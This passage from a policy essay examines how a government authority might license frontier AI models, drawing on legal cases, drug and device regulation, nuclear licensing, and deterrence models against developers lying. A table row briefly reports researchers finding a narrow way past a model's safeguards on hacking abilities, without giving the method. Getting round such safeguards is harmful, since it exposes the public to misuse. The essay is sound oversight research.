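The authority may also need a jury to fine a developer for lying. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission accused a hedge fund manager of fraud, tried him before one of its own judges and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court ruled that he had a right to a jury trial in federal court, because the fine was meant to punish him and the charge was very similar to ordinary fraud. A developer would probably have the same right if an AI authority tried to fine it for inventing a test result.

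*Jarkesy* probably doesn't stop an authority from refusing or suspending a licence without a jury, since neither is a fine. Cases about deception can be very slow, as the Boeing prosecution was, so the authority should be able to suspend a licence as soon as it has good evidence that a test result is false, and leave the fine to a later trial.

### Does approval protect the company?

The Supreme Court has ruled differently for medical devices and drugs on whether FDA approval protects a manufacturer from lawsuits under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst inside a patient's artery. The FDA had approved the catheter through its strictest review for devices, spending an average of 1,200 hours on each application. The court held that the patient couldn't sue under state law by arguing that the approved design or label was unsafe. A patient could still sue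 if the manufacturer had broken the FDA's requirements.

A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court upheld a jury's verdict against Wyeth, the maker of a drug whose label the FDA had approved. Diana Levine had lost part of her arm after an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan, and the jury found that the label should have warned more strongly against the method of injection. Wyeth argued that it had used the wording the FDA approved, but the court pointed out that the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency. The court also saw lawsuits as a useful way to uncover dangers that the FDA had missed.

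The cases came out differently mainly because Congress wrote different laws for medical devices and drugs. The device statute overrides state requirements that differ from the FDA's, but the drug statute has no similar clause for prescription drugs. If an AI statute had no clause on this, Alder and its victims could argue for years about whether a licence blocked the victims' claims.

If a company lied to get a device through the FDA's strictest procedure, *Riegel* and *Buckman* together may prevent a patient from suing over either the approved design or the lie. The simplest way to avoid this for AI is to state in the law that a licence doesn't protect the developer from lawsuits. Anthropic's framework takes this position for federal rules in general, and Cimino says the draft bill preserves state common law on liability.

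### When Alder challenges the authority

A court that reviews a licensing decision treats the authority's findings of fact differently from its reading of the law. If the authority found that Alder-4 could help someone attack a power grid, the judge would normally ask whether the evidence reasonably supported that finding, even if another expert might disagree. If the authority decided that a retrained version of Alder-4 needed another licence because it was legally a "new model", the judge would decide what the statute meant.

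The second rule comes from *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to use their own judgement when a statute is unclear. For the previous 40 years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading. The case began when a federal agency required some herring boats to carry observers and pay them up to about $710 a day, and the fishing companies argued that the law didn't let the agency charge them. An AI authority that made developers pay for outside evaluators without clear permission from Congress could face the same challenge.

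A court will probably uphold the authority's factual findings if it keeps good records, but is less likely to uphold its legal conclusions. Congress can reduce this uncertainty by expressly giving the authority discretion, for example to define which changes to a model require a new review. A judge would still check that the definition stayed within the limits of the statute. Under Anthropic's draft, the department's decisions would have even less protection, because a judge would also decide the factual questions afresh.

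In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), two companies that sold flavoured nicotine liquids for e-cigarettes had to show the FDA that selling their products was "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA had published guidance about the evidence it wanted, and then refused their applications because the evidence was too weak. The companies claimed that the FDA had unfairly changed the rules after they applied, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the guidance had left the agency enough room to reach these decisions.

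The FDA didn't win on everything. It had told applicants that their plans for keeping the products away from children were critical, then decided not to read the plans. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether that mistake mattered. An AI authority can therefore develop its standards as it learns, provided it explains any departure from what it told applicants. It should also read any security plan it asks Alder to submit.

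### Licensing and free speech

Under the First Amendment, American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed that publication would harm national security. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that requires a licence first might be a prior restraint.

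Courts have not settled whether the US Constitution's protection of free speech limits the government's power to require licences for AI systems. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that requiring a licence to export the source code of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Model weights seem less like speech than source code does, because programmers write and read source code, while weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

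The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised free-speech concerns about the draft that preceded FRONTIER and linked them to the June order against Anthropic's models. These concerns make most sense if officials can refuse a model because of the opinions in its output, as officials in China can. An authority that tests only whether a model helps people attack power grids or make pathogens has a much better defence, because it judges what the model enables people to do.

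If the courts treated licensing as a restraint on speech, the law might have to look more like Anthropic's draft. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's procedure for licensing films. It held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court quickly and prove the case there, and could delay the film only briefly while doing so. Applied to AI licensing, these rules would put the burden of proof on the government. The Court has since allowed permit systems without these protections when the decision doesn't depend on the content of speech, so a narrowly written AI statute might not need them.

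The First Amendment already protects developers from official retaliation, whether or not a model is speech. Judge Lin based her ruling against the Pentagon on this protection (Faegre Drinker, 2026). An authority that refused Alder a licence because Alder had criticised the president would break the same rule.

### When nobody knows whether it's legal

If Alder had applied for a licence in 2024 and stated that it had trained Alder-4 lawfully on millions of books, an authority could have found out where the books came from but not whether the training was lawful. No American court had yet decided whether training such a model on copyrighted books without permission was legal.

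*Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) shows how hard the answer would have been to predict. Three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned many printed books and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were both "fair use", an exception to copyright that allows some uses without permission. But he ruled that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

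An official asked to approve "the training data" would have had to assess the training separately from how the company obtained each copy, which would have required purchase records and download logs. Even then, the official couldn't have been sure of the answer. Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model could flood the market with competing books.

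The authority could refuse every application that depends on unsettled law. This would keep many useful systems off the market for years, and would let anyone with a plausible lawsuit delay a competitor. It could instead decide the copyright question itself, but the authority would have no special expertise in copyright, and a court wouldn't have to follow its answer. If it simply accepted Alder's statement, customers might think that officials had confirmed it. American federal courts don't answer hypothetical questions, so the authority couldn't ask a judge for a ruling in advance either. (European national courts can refer a question of EU law during a case, as a German court did in *Schmitt*, but they also need a real dispute first.)

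A better approach is for the authority to check the facts and leave the disputed point of law undecided. Alder would list how it got each collection of books, state why it believes each use was legal, and disclose any lawsuits or rulings against that view. The authority would verify the list. The licence would state that the authority had confirmed where the books came from and had made no finding on whether copyright law allowed the training. Alder would have to report any important new ruling, and the authority could reopen the licence if the training turned out to be illegal.

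This approach works for copyright because a company can usually pay authors later, and the authority could require Alder to show that it had enough money or insurance to do so. The same approach would be bad for an uncertain rule that protects people from serious physical harm. If Alder's lawyers had a plausible argument that a safety law didn't cover Alder-4, and a mistake could kill thousands of people, the authority should refuse the licence until a court or Congress had settled the question.

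### Between an agency and a court

The United States has long combined features of a licensing authority and a court in regulating nuclear power. When somebody contests an application to build or run a reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can appoint a licensing board, typically one lawyer and two technical experts. A nearby town or an environmental group can take part if the licence might affect it and it files a specific, supported objection. The board hears witnesses under oath, as a court does, but its technical members can ask their own questions about pipes and welding. The company has to prove that it should get the licence, and the losing side can appeal to the commission and then to a federal court.

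In January 1984, a licensing board refused to license the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois. It no longer trusted the company's checks on its contractors' work, so it couldn't rely on claims that they had built the plant properly. It had not found that the reactor was about to fail. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the licensing board approved the plant that October after further hearings and inspections. Under a law like Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to prove that the plant posed an imminent danger.

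The hearings can be slow, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to streamline them and speed up licensing. An AI authority could limit delays by using a board only for disputes its staff couldn't resolve. A board made up of a lawyer, a machine learning researcher and a power engineer could spend two weeks on whether Alder-4 would manage the tenth step, and order another month of tests if the answer remained unclear. The board could hear the details in private and publish a version of them that wouldn't help an attacker.

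Judges in German administrative courts, unlike those in American courts, have to investigate the facts themselves and aren't limited to the evidence the two sides offer. In 1977, a court in Freiburg used this power to block a nuclear plant planned at Wyhl. After hearing experts, it decided that the reactor needed an extra shield, which the licensing authority hadn't required, in case its pressure vessel burst. A higher court reversed the decision in 1982.

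Germany's Federal Administrative Court agreed with the higher court in 1985. It held that the licensing authority was responsible for weighing disputed scientific evidence about risk. Judges should check whether the authority had investigated thoroughly and considered the relevant scientific opinions, the court said, but shouldn't replace its assessment with their own. Under this rule, a German judge could overturn a licence for Alder-4 if the authority had never tried to find out whether the model could complete the tenth step, but wouldn't try to decide that question.

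## What the cases share, where they differ, and the check they suggest

A court cannot judge whether an authority investigated thoroughly until someone has worked out what a thorough investigation involves. Past cases are the best guide because each includes a claim, an attempt to check it and a record of what happened next.

| Case | Claim | How people checked it | What they missed | How the truth came out | What changed |
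|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide elixir, 1937 | The medicine was fit to sell | The maker's laboratory tested flavour, appearance and fragrance | It was poisonous | Patients died, and an outside laboratory tested it | A 1938 law required safety data before sale |
| Ranbaxy's generic drugs | Stability tests took place on schedule | FDA staff read the applications | False dates | A former executive told the FDA | The company paid $500 million |
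| Boeing 737 MAX, certified 2017 | MCAS was a small addition to an existing system | Boeing employees made most findings for the FAA | MCAS had become stronger and relied on one sensor | Two aircraft crashed | A 2020 law required disclosure and restricted delegation |
| PIP breast implants | The implants contained approved gel | A certifier paid by PIP made announced visits | Industrial gel | Ruptures and a tip-off led to an inspection | The EU made surprise audits compulsory |
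| Gujarat factories | Pollution was within legal limits | Auditors paid by the factories took readings | Most violations | Engineers repeated the readings | New rules for auditors cut false reports by about 80% in an experiment |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning | METR questioned Anthropic | Nothing known on this point | Anthropic investigated when METR asked for details | Anthropic revised its risk report |
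| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the public | Government and private testers attacked the safeguards | A narrow way past them | Amazon researchers found it | The government restricted access for 18 days, and Anthropic trained a new filter |
| Byron nuclear plant, 1984 | Contractors had built the plant properly | A licensing board heard witnesses under oath | Nothing known | The board found it couldn't trust the company's checks | Further inspections, then a licence |

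At Ranbaxy, Boeing and PIP, the checkers relied mainly on documents the companies had written. The problems came to light through people or events the companies didn't control, such as a former executive, a crash or a ruptured implant. An authority can therefore learn more by comparing records kept by different people than by reading one set closely.

Announced visits gave PIP time to hide its gel, but surprise visits would have helped little in the MAX case, because Boeing employees who represented the FAA were already in the building every day.

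Boeing strengthened MCAS halfway through the review, and PIP changed its gel while it held a certificate. In both cases, the approval was then based on a description that no longer matched the product. Ranbaxy's case differs because its test dates were already false when it filed them.

Insiders exposed Ranbaxy and Volkswagen, but whistleblowers aren't reliable enough to replace other checks. At Boeing, employees who acted for the FAA knew about the ten-second simulator result, but apparently none of them told the agency. An authority should protect whistleblowers without assuming that one will come forward.

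Fable 5 differs from the other cases because Anthropic's claim may have been true and the government may have overreacted. The Byron and Opus checks worked, and in both, the checkers could question the company about its answers.

The table can't show how often checks succeed, because it consists mostly of failures that became public. Successful checks attract little attention, and undiscovered lies can't be included. Only the Gujarat study had a control group. The table also provides little evidence about wrongful refusals, because nobody investigates the refusal of a good product as thoroughly as a plane crash.

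### When lying pays

Suppose Alder knows that an honest application for Alder-4 would fail. Let *G* be what Alder gains from approval, *F* the penalty for lying, and *p* the chance that the authority detects the lie before it approves the model. An honest application earns Alder nothing. Lying gains *G* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *F* with probability *p*, so it pays on average if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pF*, or equivalently *p* < *G*/(*G* + *F*)

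If approval is worth $1 billion, the authority needs these chances of detection to make lying unprofitable:

| Penalty | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| $1 million, California's maximum for one violation | 99.9% |
| $10 million | 99% |
| $180 million, roughly six months of daily fines under the FRONTIER bill | 85% |
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $9 billion | 10% |

Refusing the application doesn't count as a penalty here, because an honest application would have failed too. The authority can go beyond a fine and threaten to suspend Alder's other licences, as the FDA can stop reviewing a dishonest company's other applications. If those licences are worth $5 billion to Alder, the required chance of detection falls to about 17%.

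*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from a similar model that the chance of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. In the formula, doubling either *F* or *p* doubles the expected penalty, but doubling *p* also reduces the expected gain.

High detection rates are hard to reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control inspected. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a particular fault in one audit, and about a 69% chance over three annual audits. A licensing authority gets only one such audit before release. With a 32% chance of detection, it would need a penalty above $2.1 billion to deter a developer with $1 billion at stake.

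Late detection makes matters worse, because Alder keeps what it has already earned. If the authority always catches the lie, but only after Alder has made half of its $1 billion, a $10 million fine leaves Alder $490 million better off. The authority would have to recover the profits as well as impose a fine.

Making a false file more expensive to prepare also helps. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which studies AI agents that report to one another, adds the cost of producing each report to the same basic formula. If Alder had to spend $200 million more on a convincing false file than on an honest one, a $10 million penalty would deter it from lying if the authority had about a 79% chance of detecting the lie, down from 99%. An authority can raise this cost by asking for several records that have to match, such as test logs, computing bills and messages between staff.

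The formula assumes that Alder cares only about its average profit and knows the chance of being caught. Many managers wouldn't lie even if lying were profitable, and some would fear prison more than any fine on the company. The formula also doesn't apply to honest mistakes or to facts that nobody connected, which explain much of what went wrong with the MAX.

### When an unsafe applicant applies anyway

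A developer can also get a dangerous model approved without lying if the model happens to do well in the tests. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how the chance of passing by luck affects which developers apply.

In one example, a drug company can pay $10 million for a trial. An effective drug has an 80% chance of approval and an ineffective one has a 5% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to earn only $5 million from the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to earn $50 million and runs the trial. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one and all the companies run trials, about 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

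More generally, let *c* be the cost of testing, *R* the value of approval and α the chance that the authority wrongly approves an unsafe product. An applicant that knows its product is unsafe loses money on average if

α*R* < *c*, or equivalently α < *c*/*R*

The right standard of evidence therefore depends on how profitable approval would be. Bates and colleagues apply this to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. The table gives the average profit from submitting a drug that the company knows doesn't work:

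| What the drug needs for approval | If approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a strong result | −$45 million | About zero | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, although the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on similar evidence. Bates and colleagues leave out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for weak drugs, which all discourage bluffing. The result also depends heavily on the assumed costs. An earlier analysis by the economist Aleksey Tetenov found that, for an average drug, a wrongful approval rate of up to 15% would not attract bluffers.

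For a frontier model, the ratio *c*/*R* could be tiny. By the time Alder applies for release, it has already paid for training, so only the further cost of testing and applying affects its decision. If that cost is $5 million and approval is worth $5 billion, the chance of wrongful approval has to be below 0.1%. With 299 random tests, a model that gives dangerous answers 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing. The authority would need 688 tests to bring that chance below 0.1%.

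Two of the assumptions behind this result are doubtful for AI. Bates and colleagues assume that the company can't tamper with the evidence, and the formula offers protection only if each extra attempt costs enough. Both assumptions fail if Alder can run an automated test in private for almost nothing and submit the best of 50 attempts. The authority should therefore run the deciding test itself and count every attempt.

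They also assume that the company knows whether its product is good. Suppose Alder thinks there is only a 1% chance that its model is safe, a safe model has an 80% chance of approval, and an unsafe one has a 0.5% chance. Alder's overall chance of approval is about 1.3%. If approval is worth $1 billion, Alder can expect about $13 million from applying, which exceeds the $10 million cost of testing, so it will apply. A developer certain that its model was unsafe would not. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, include this kind of private belief in their mathematical model and test it against public data on drug approvals. A strict threshold can deter developers who know their models are unsafe, but the authority will still receive many applications for unsafe models from developers who think theirs might be safe.

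The authority can grant permission gradually. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the approach to evidence that arrives in stages, using a running score. An unsafe applicant has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, and so on, even if it watches the results come in and stops at the most favourable moment.

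Suppose testing costs Alder $10 million. The authority could allow a limited release worth $100 million when the score reaches 20, and a full release worth another $1 billion when it reaches 200. If Alder-4 is unsafe, Alder can expect at most $5 million from each stage (100/20 and 1,000/200), so on average it can't make a profit. This is a good argument for licensing a model in stages. But limiting the developer's profit doesn't limit the harm from an unsafe model, and a 5% chance of a limited release may be too high for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

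### Who controls the research

Besides choosing whether to apply, a company chooses how much research to do first. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research as it goes and an evaluator that decides whether to approve the product. The company stops when the evidence is good enough for approval, or when it is so bad that further research isn't worth the money. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which they match to periods in American drug regulation:

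- The company chooses when to apply, and the evaluator has to accept or reject the product on the evidence it gets. This resembles the period before 1938, when doctors and patients judged drugs already on sale.
- The evaluator can keep asking for more research, as the FDA could after 1938.
- The evaluator commits to a standard before the research starts, as the FDA could after 1962.

Wrongful approvals are most common when the company controls the timing, because it stops as soon as the evaluator would barely approve. They are least common when the evaluator can always ask for more evidence, but this also causes the most wrongful rejections, because companies facing a very high standard give up on products that might have turned out well. A standard set in advance falls between the two. The evaluator chooses a somewhat lower standard to keep companies researching, and both sides do better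 than when it can keep asking for more.

If research were free and delay harmless, a standard set in advance would eliminate both kinds of error. But the evaluator ignores what its demands cost the company, so once research is expensive enough and delay harmful enough, society is better off leaving control with the company.

For AI, the result gives good support to publishing the standard before testing begins, but much weaker support to leaving developers in control, because many AI tests are cheap and Henry and Ottaviani assume that companies report results truthfully, which Ranbaxy did not do. Their welfare comparison also counts only the company and the evaluator, so it leaves out harm to anyone else unless the evaluator takes that harm fully into account.

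Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, later compared authorisation with liability and with withdrawing a product after bad news, and concluded that authorisation should be lenient whenever regulators use it. This conclusion is easier to accept for a model that runs on Alder's own servers than for one whose weights have been published.

### A check in eight steps

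The cases and the models suggest the following order for checking Alder's application. The authority would start with the cheap steps that could end the process early, and leave the most expensive tests until it knows what it is testing.

1. Alder files a complete application under oath. The authority has already published a list of what the file must contain, which tests will count and what result is needed to pass. Alder has to include abandoned tests, results that came out worse, and the evidence for any assumption on which its safety argument depends. The MAX supports this duty to volunteer information, because the ten-second response stayed in Boeing's files. There is less support for the oath, since Ranbaxy lied despite the threat of prosecution and an oath can't catch honest mistakes.

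2. The authority confirms which model it is examining. It records a hash of the model's files, along with the instructions, tools and filters that customers will get. Alder also lists its other models, including those it uses only internally, because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an audit of the best-behaved system can miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. PIP and the MAX show what happens when the approved description and the product differ. The weak point is a model that runs on Alder's servers, since methods for proving what customers receive are still new. No fine can deter a switch that the authority has no chance of noticing, which is why *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) combines penalties with checks on how the model behaves in use.

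3. The authority checks whether the model and its planned uses are legal. It separates the facts from the law, refuses anything plainly prohibited and lists any legal question that remains unsettled. Doing this early avoids spending weeks testing a model that the authority would have to refuse anyway. None of the cases in the table tests whether this order works better, so the argument for it rests on cost. Some legal questions will also have to wait for the tests, such as whether an image generator's filters are adequate.

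4. Inspectors compare a sample of Alder's records. They choose the entries themselves, arrive without warning and look for mismatches between records that different people keep. PIP's gel purchases are the best example of what this can reveal. The authority should also check some claims more often than others. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an authority that sets the chance of an audit according to what each applicant reports. In practice, a claim that exempts a model from stricter rules deserves more audits than an admission that the rules apply. Sampling is weak against a single crucial lie, so inspectors should read every record of a serious incident.

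5. The authority repeats some of Alder's tests and runs new ones. Gujarat gives strong evidence that repeat measurements expose false reports, and that they can make checkers more honest when combined with better rules on pay and assignment. The elixir shows why new tests matter too. The evidence is weaker for new AI tests, which can easily miss a dangerous ability.

6. A second team tries to show that the first team is wrong. It has its own budget and gets all the evidence, and its job is to make the best case for refusal. It should look for dangers that arise when harmless parts work together, as a faulty sensor and MCAS did. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a computer system by combining small weaknesses. Nobody has run an experiment comparing approvals with and without such a team. The Nimrod case is a warning that an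 independent check can be an empty formality.

7. The authority publishes a decision with reasons and conditions. It states what it verified, what it assumed and which version it approved, and Alder can correct factual errors before publication but can't veto the decision. The order against Fable 5 shows how little a company can learn from a decision without reasons. Conditions should be specific enough to check, such as a ban on letting the model make payments. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise favour limits on frontier AI that outsiders can verify and audit. Written reasons make errors easier to find, but they don't make the underlying tests any better.

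8. The authority examines the model again after important changes. The MAX and PIP provide strong evidence that a product can outgrow its approval, but they don't show how much testing each change needs. The authority could start with automated tests on every version, slower tests after the riskiest updates, and anonymous purchases to check what customers are getting.

Reviews of Alder's licence should have stated triggers, because Alder may invest less if it could lose the licence at any time. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies decisions where important information appears only after an activity starts, and undoing the activity is costly. It finds that a regulator should sometimes commit not to reconsider, which is a reason to limit re-examination. A change to the model is a suitable trigger because Alder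 chooses when to make it, so a review then creates much less uncertainty than one without a stated trigger. A serious incident should also be a trigger, because the authority would otherwise have to ignore what is probably the best evidence it will get.

### Cost, delay, staffing and confidentiality

If the full check takes 25 people ten weeks, it requires about five person-years of work, or $2 million at $400,000 per person per year. Twelve such checks a year would cost about $24 million, excluding computing power, while CAISI's entire reported budget is $15 million. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that salaries would be a small expense by the standards of frontier AI.

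Delay would cost far more. If Alder-4 would bring in $5 billion a year, a ten-week wait would postpone almost $1 billion of revenue, and Alder may lose some of it for good if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. Doubling the team would cost another $2 million, and even if that saved only two weeks, Alder would receive about $190 million of revenue sooner. Developers should therefore be willing to pay fees for a well-staffed authority, provided the fees don't depend on the result.

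The authority can also save time by working on several steps at once. Inspectors can read records while the automated tests run, and the second team can start before the first has finished. Even so, Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their second level of assurance to take months at least, so a 30-day deadline would limit the authority to a much shallower check.

Money alone may not solve the staffing problem. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and they would have private firms do most of the auditing under public supervision. They also want a body to audit the auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Private firms could help with steps 5 and 6. But Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. There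 are so few frontier developers that every specialist AI auditor would be in that position. If the authority assigned and paid the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, no developer could punish an auditor by switching to another. The authority would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a poor audit.

A full check would give outsiders access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and a central store of several companies' weights would be an obvious target for spies. Testers should instead examine the weights on secured machines at the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under strict confidentiality agreements. The authority also has to keep its private test questions from Alder, which is difficult on Alder's own machines unless the hardware can hide the questions.

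If the authority finds that one of Alder's published claims is false, it should say so publicly, even if it has to withhold the details of the test that revealed it. Otherwise it would repeat the problem at the FDA, where inspectors' findings of falsified trial data often stayed confidential.
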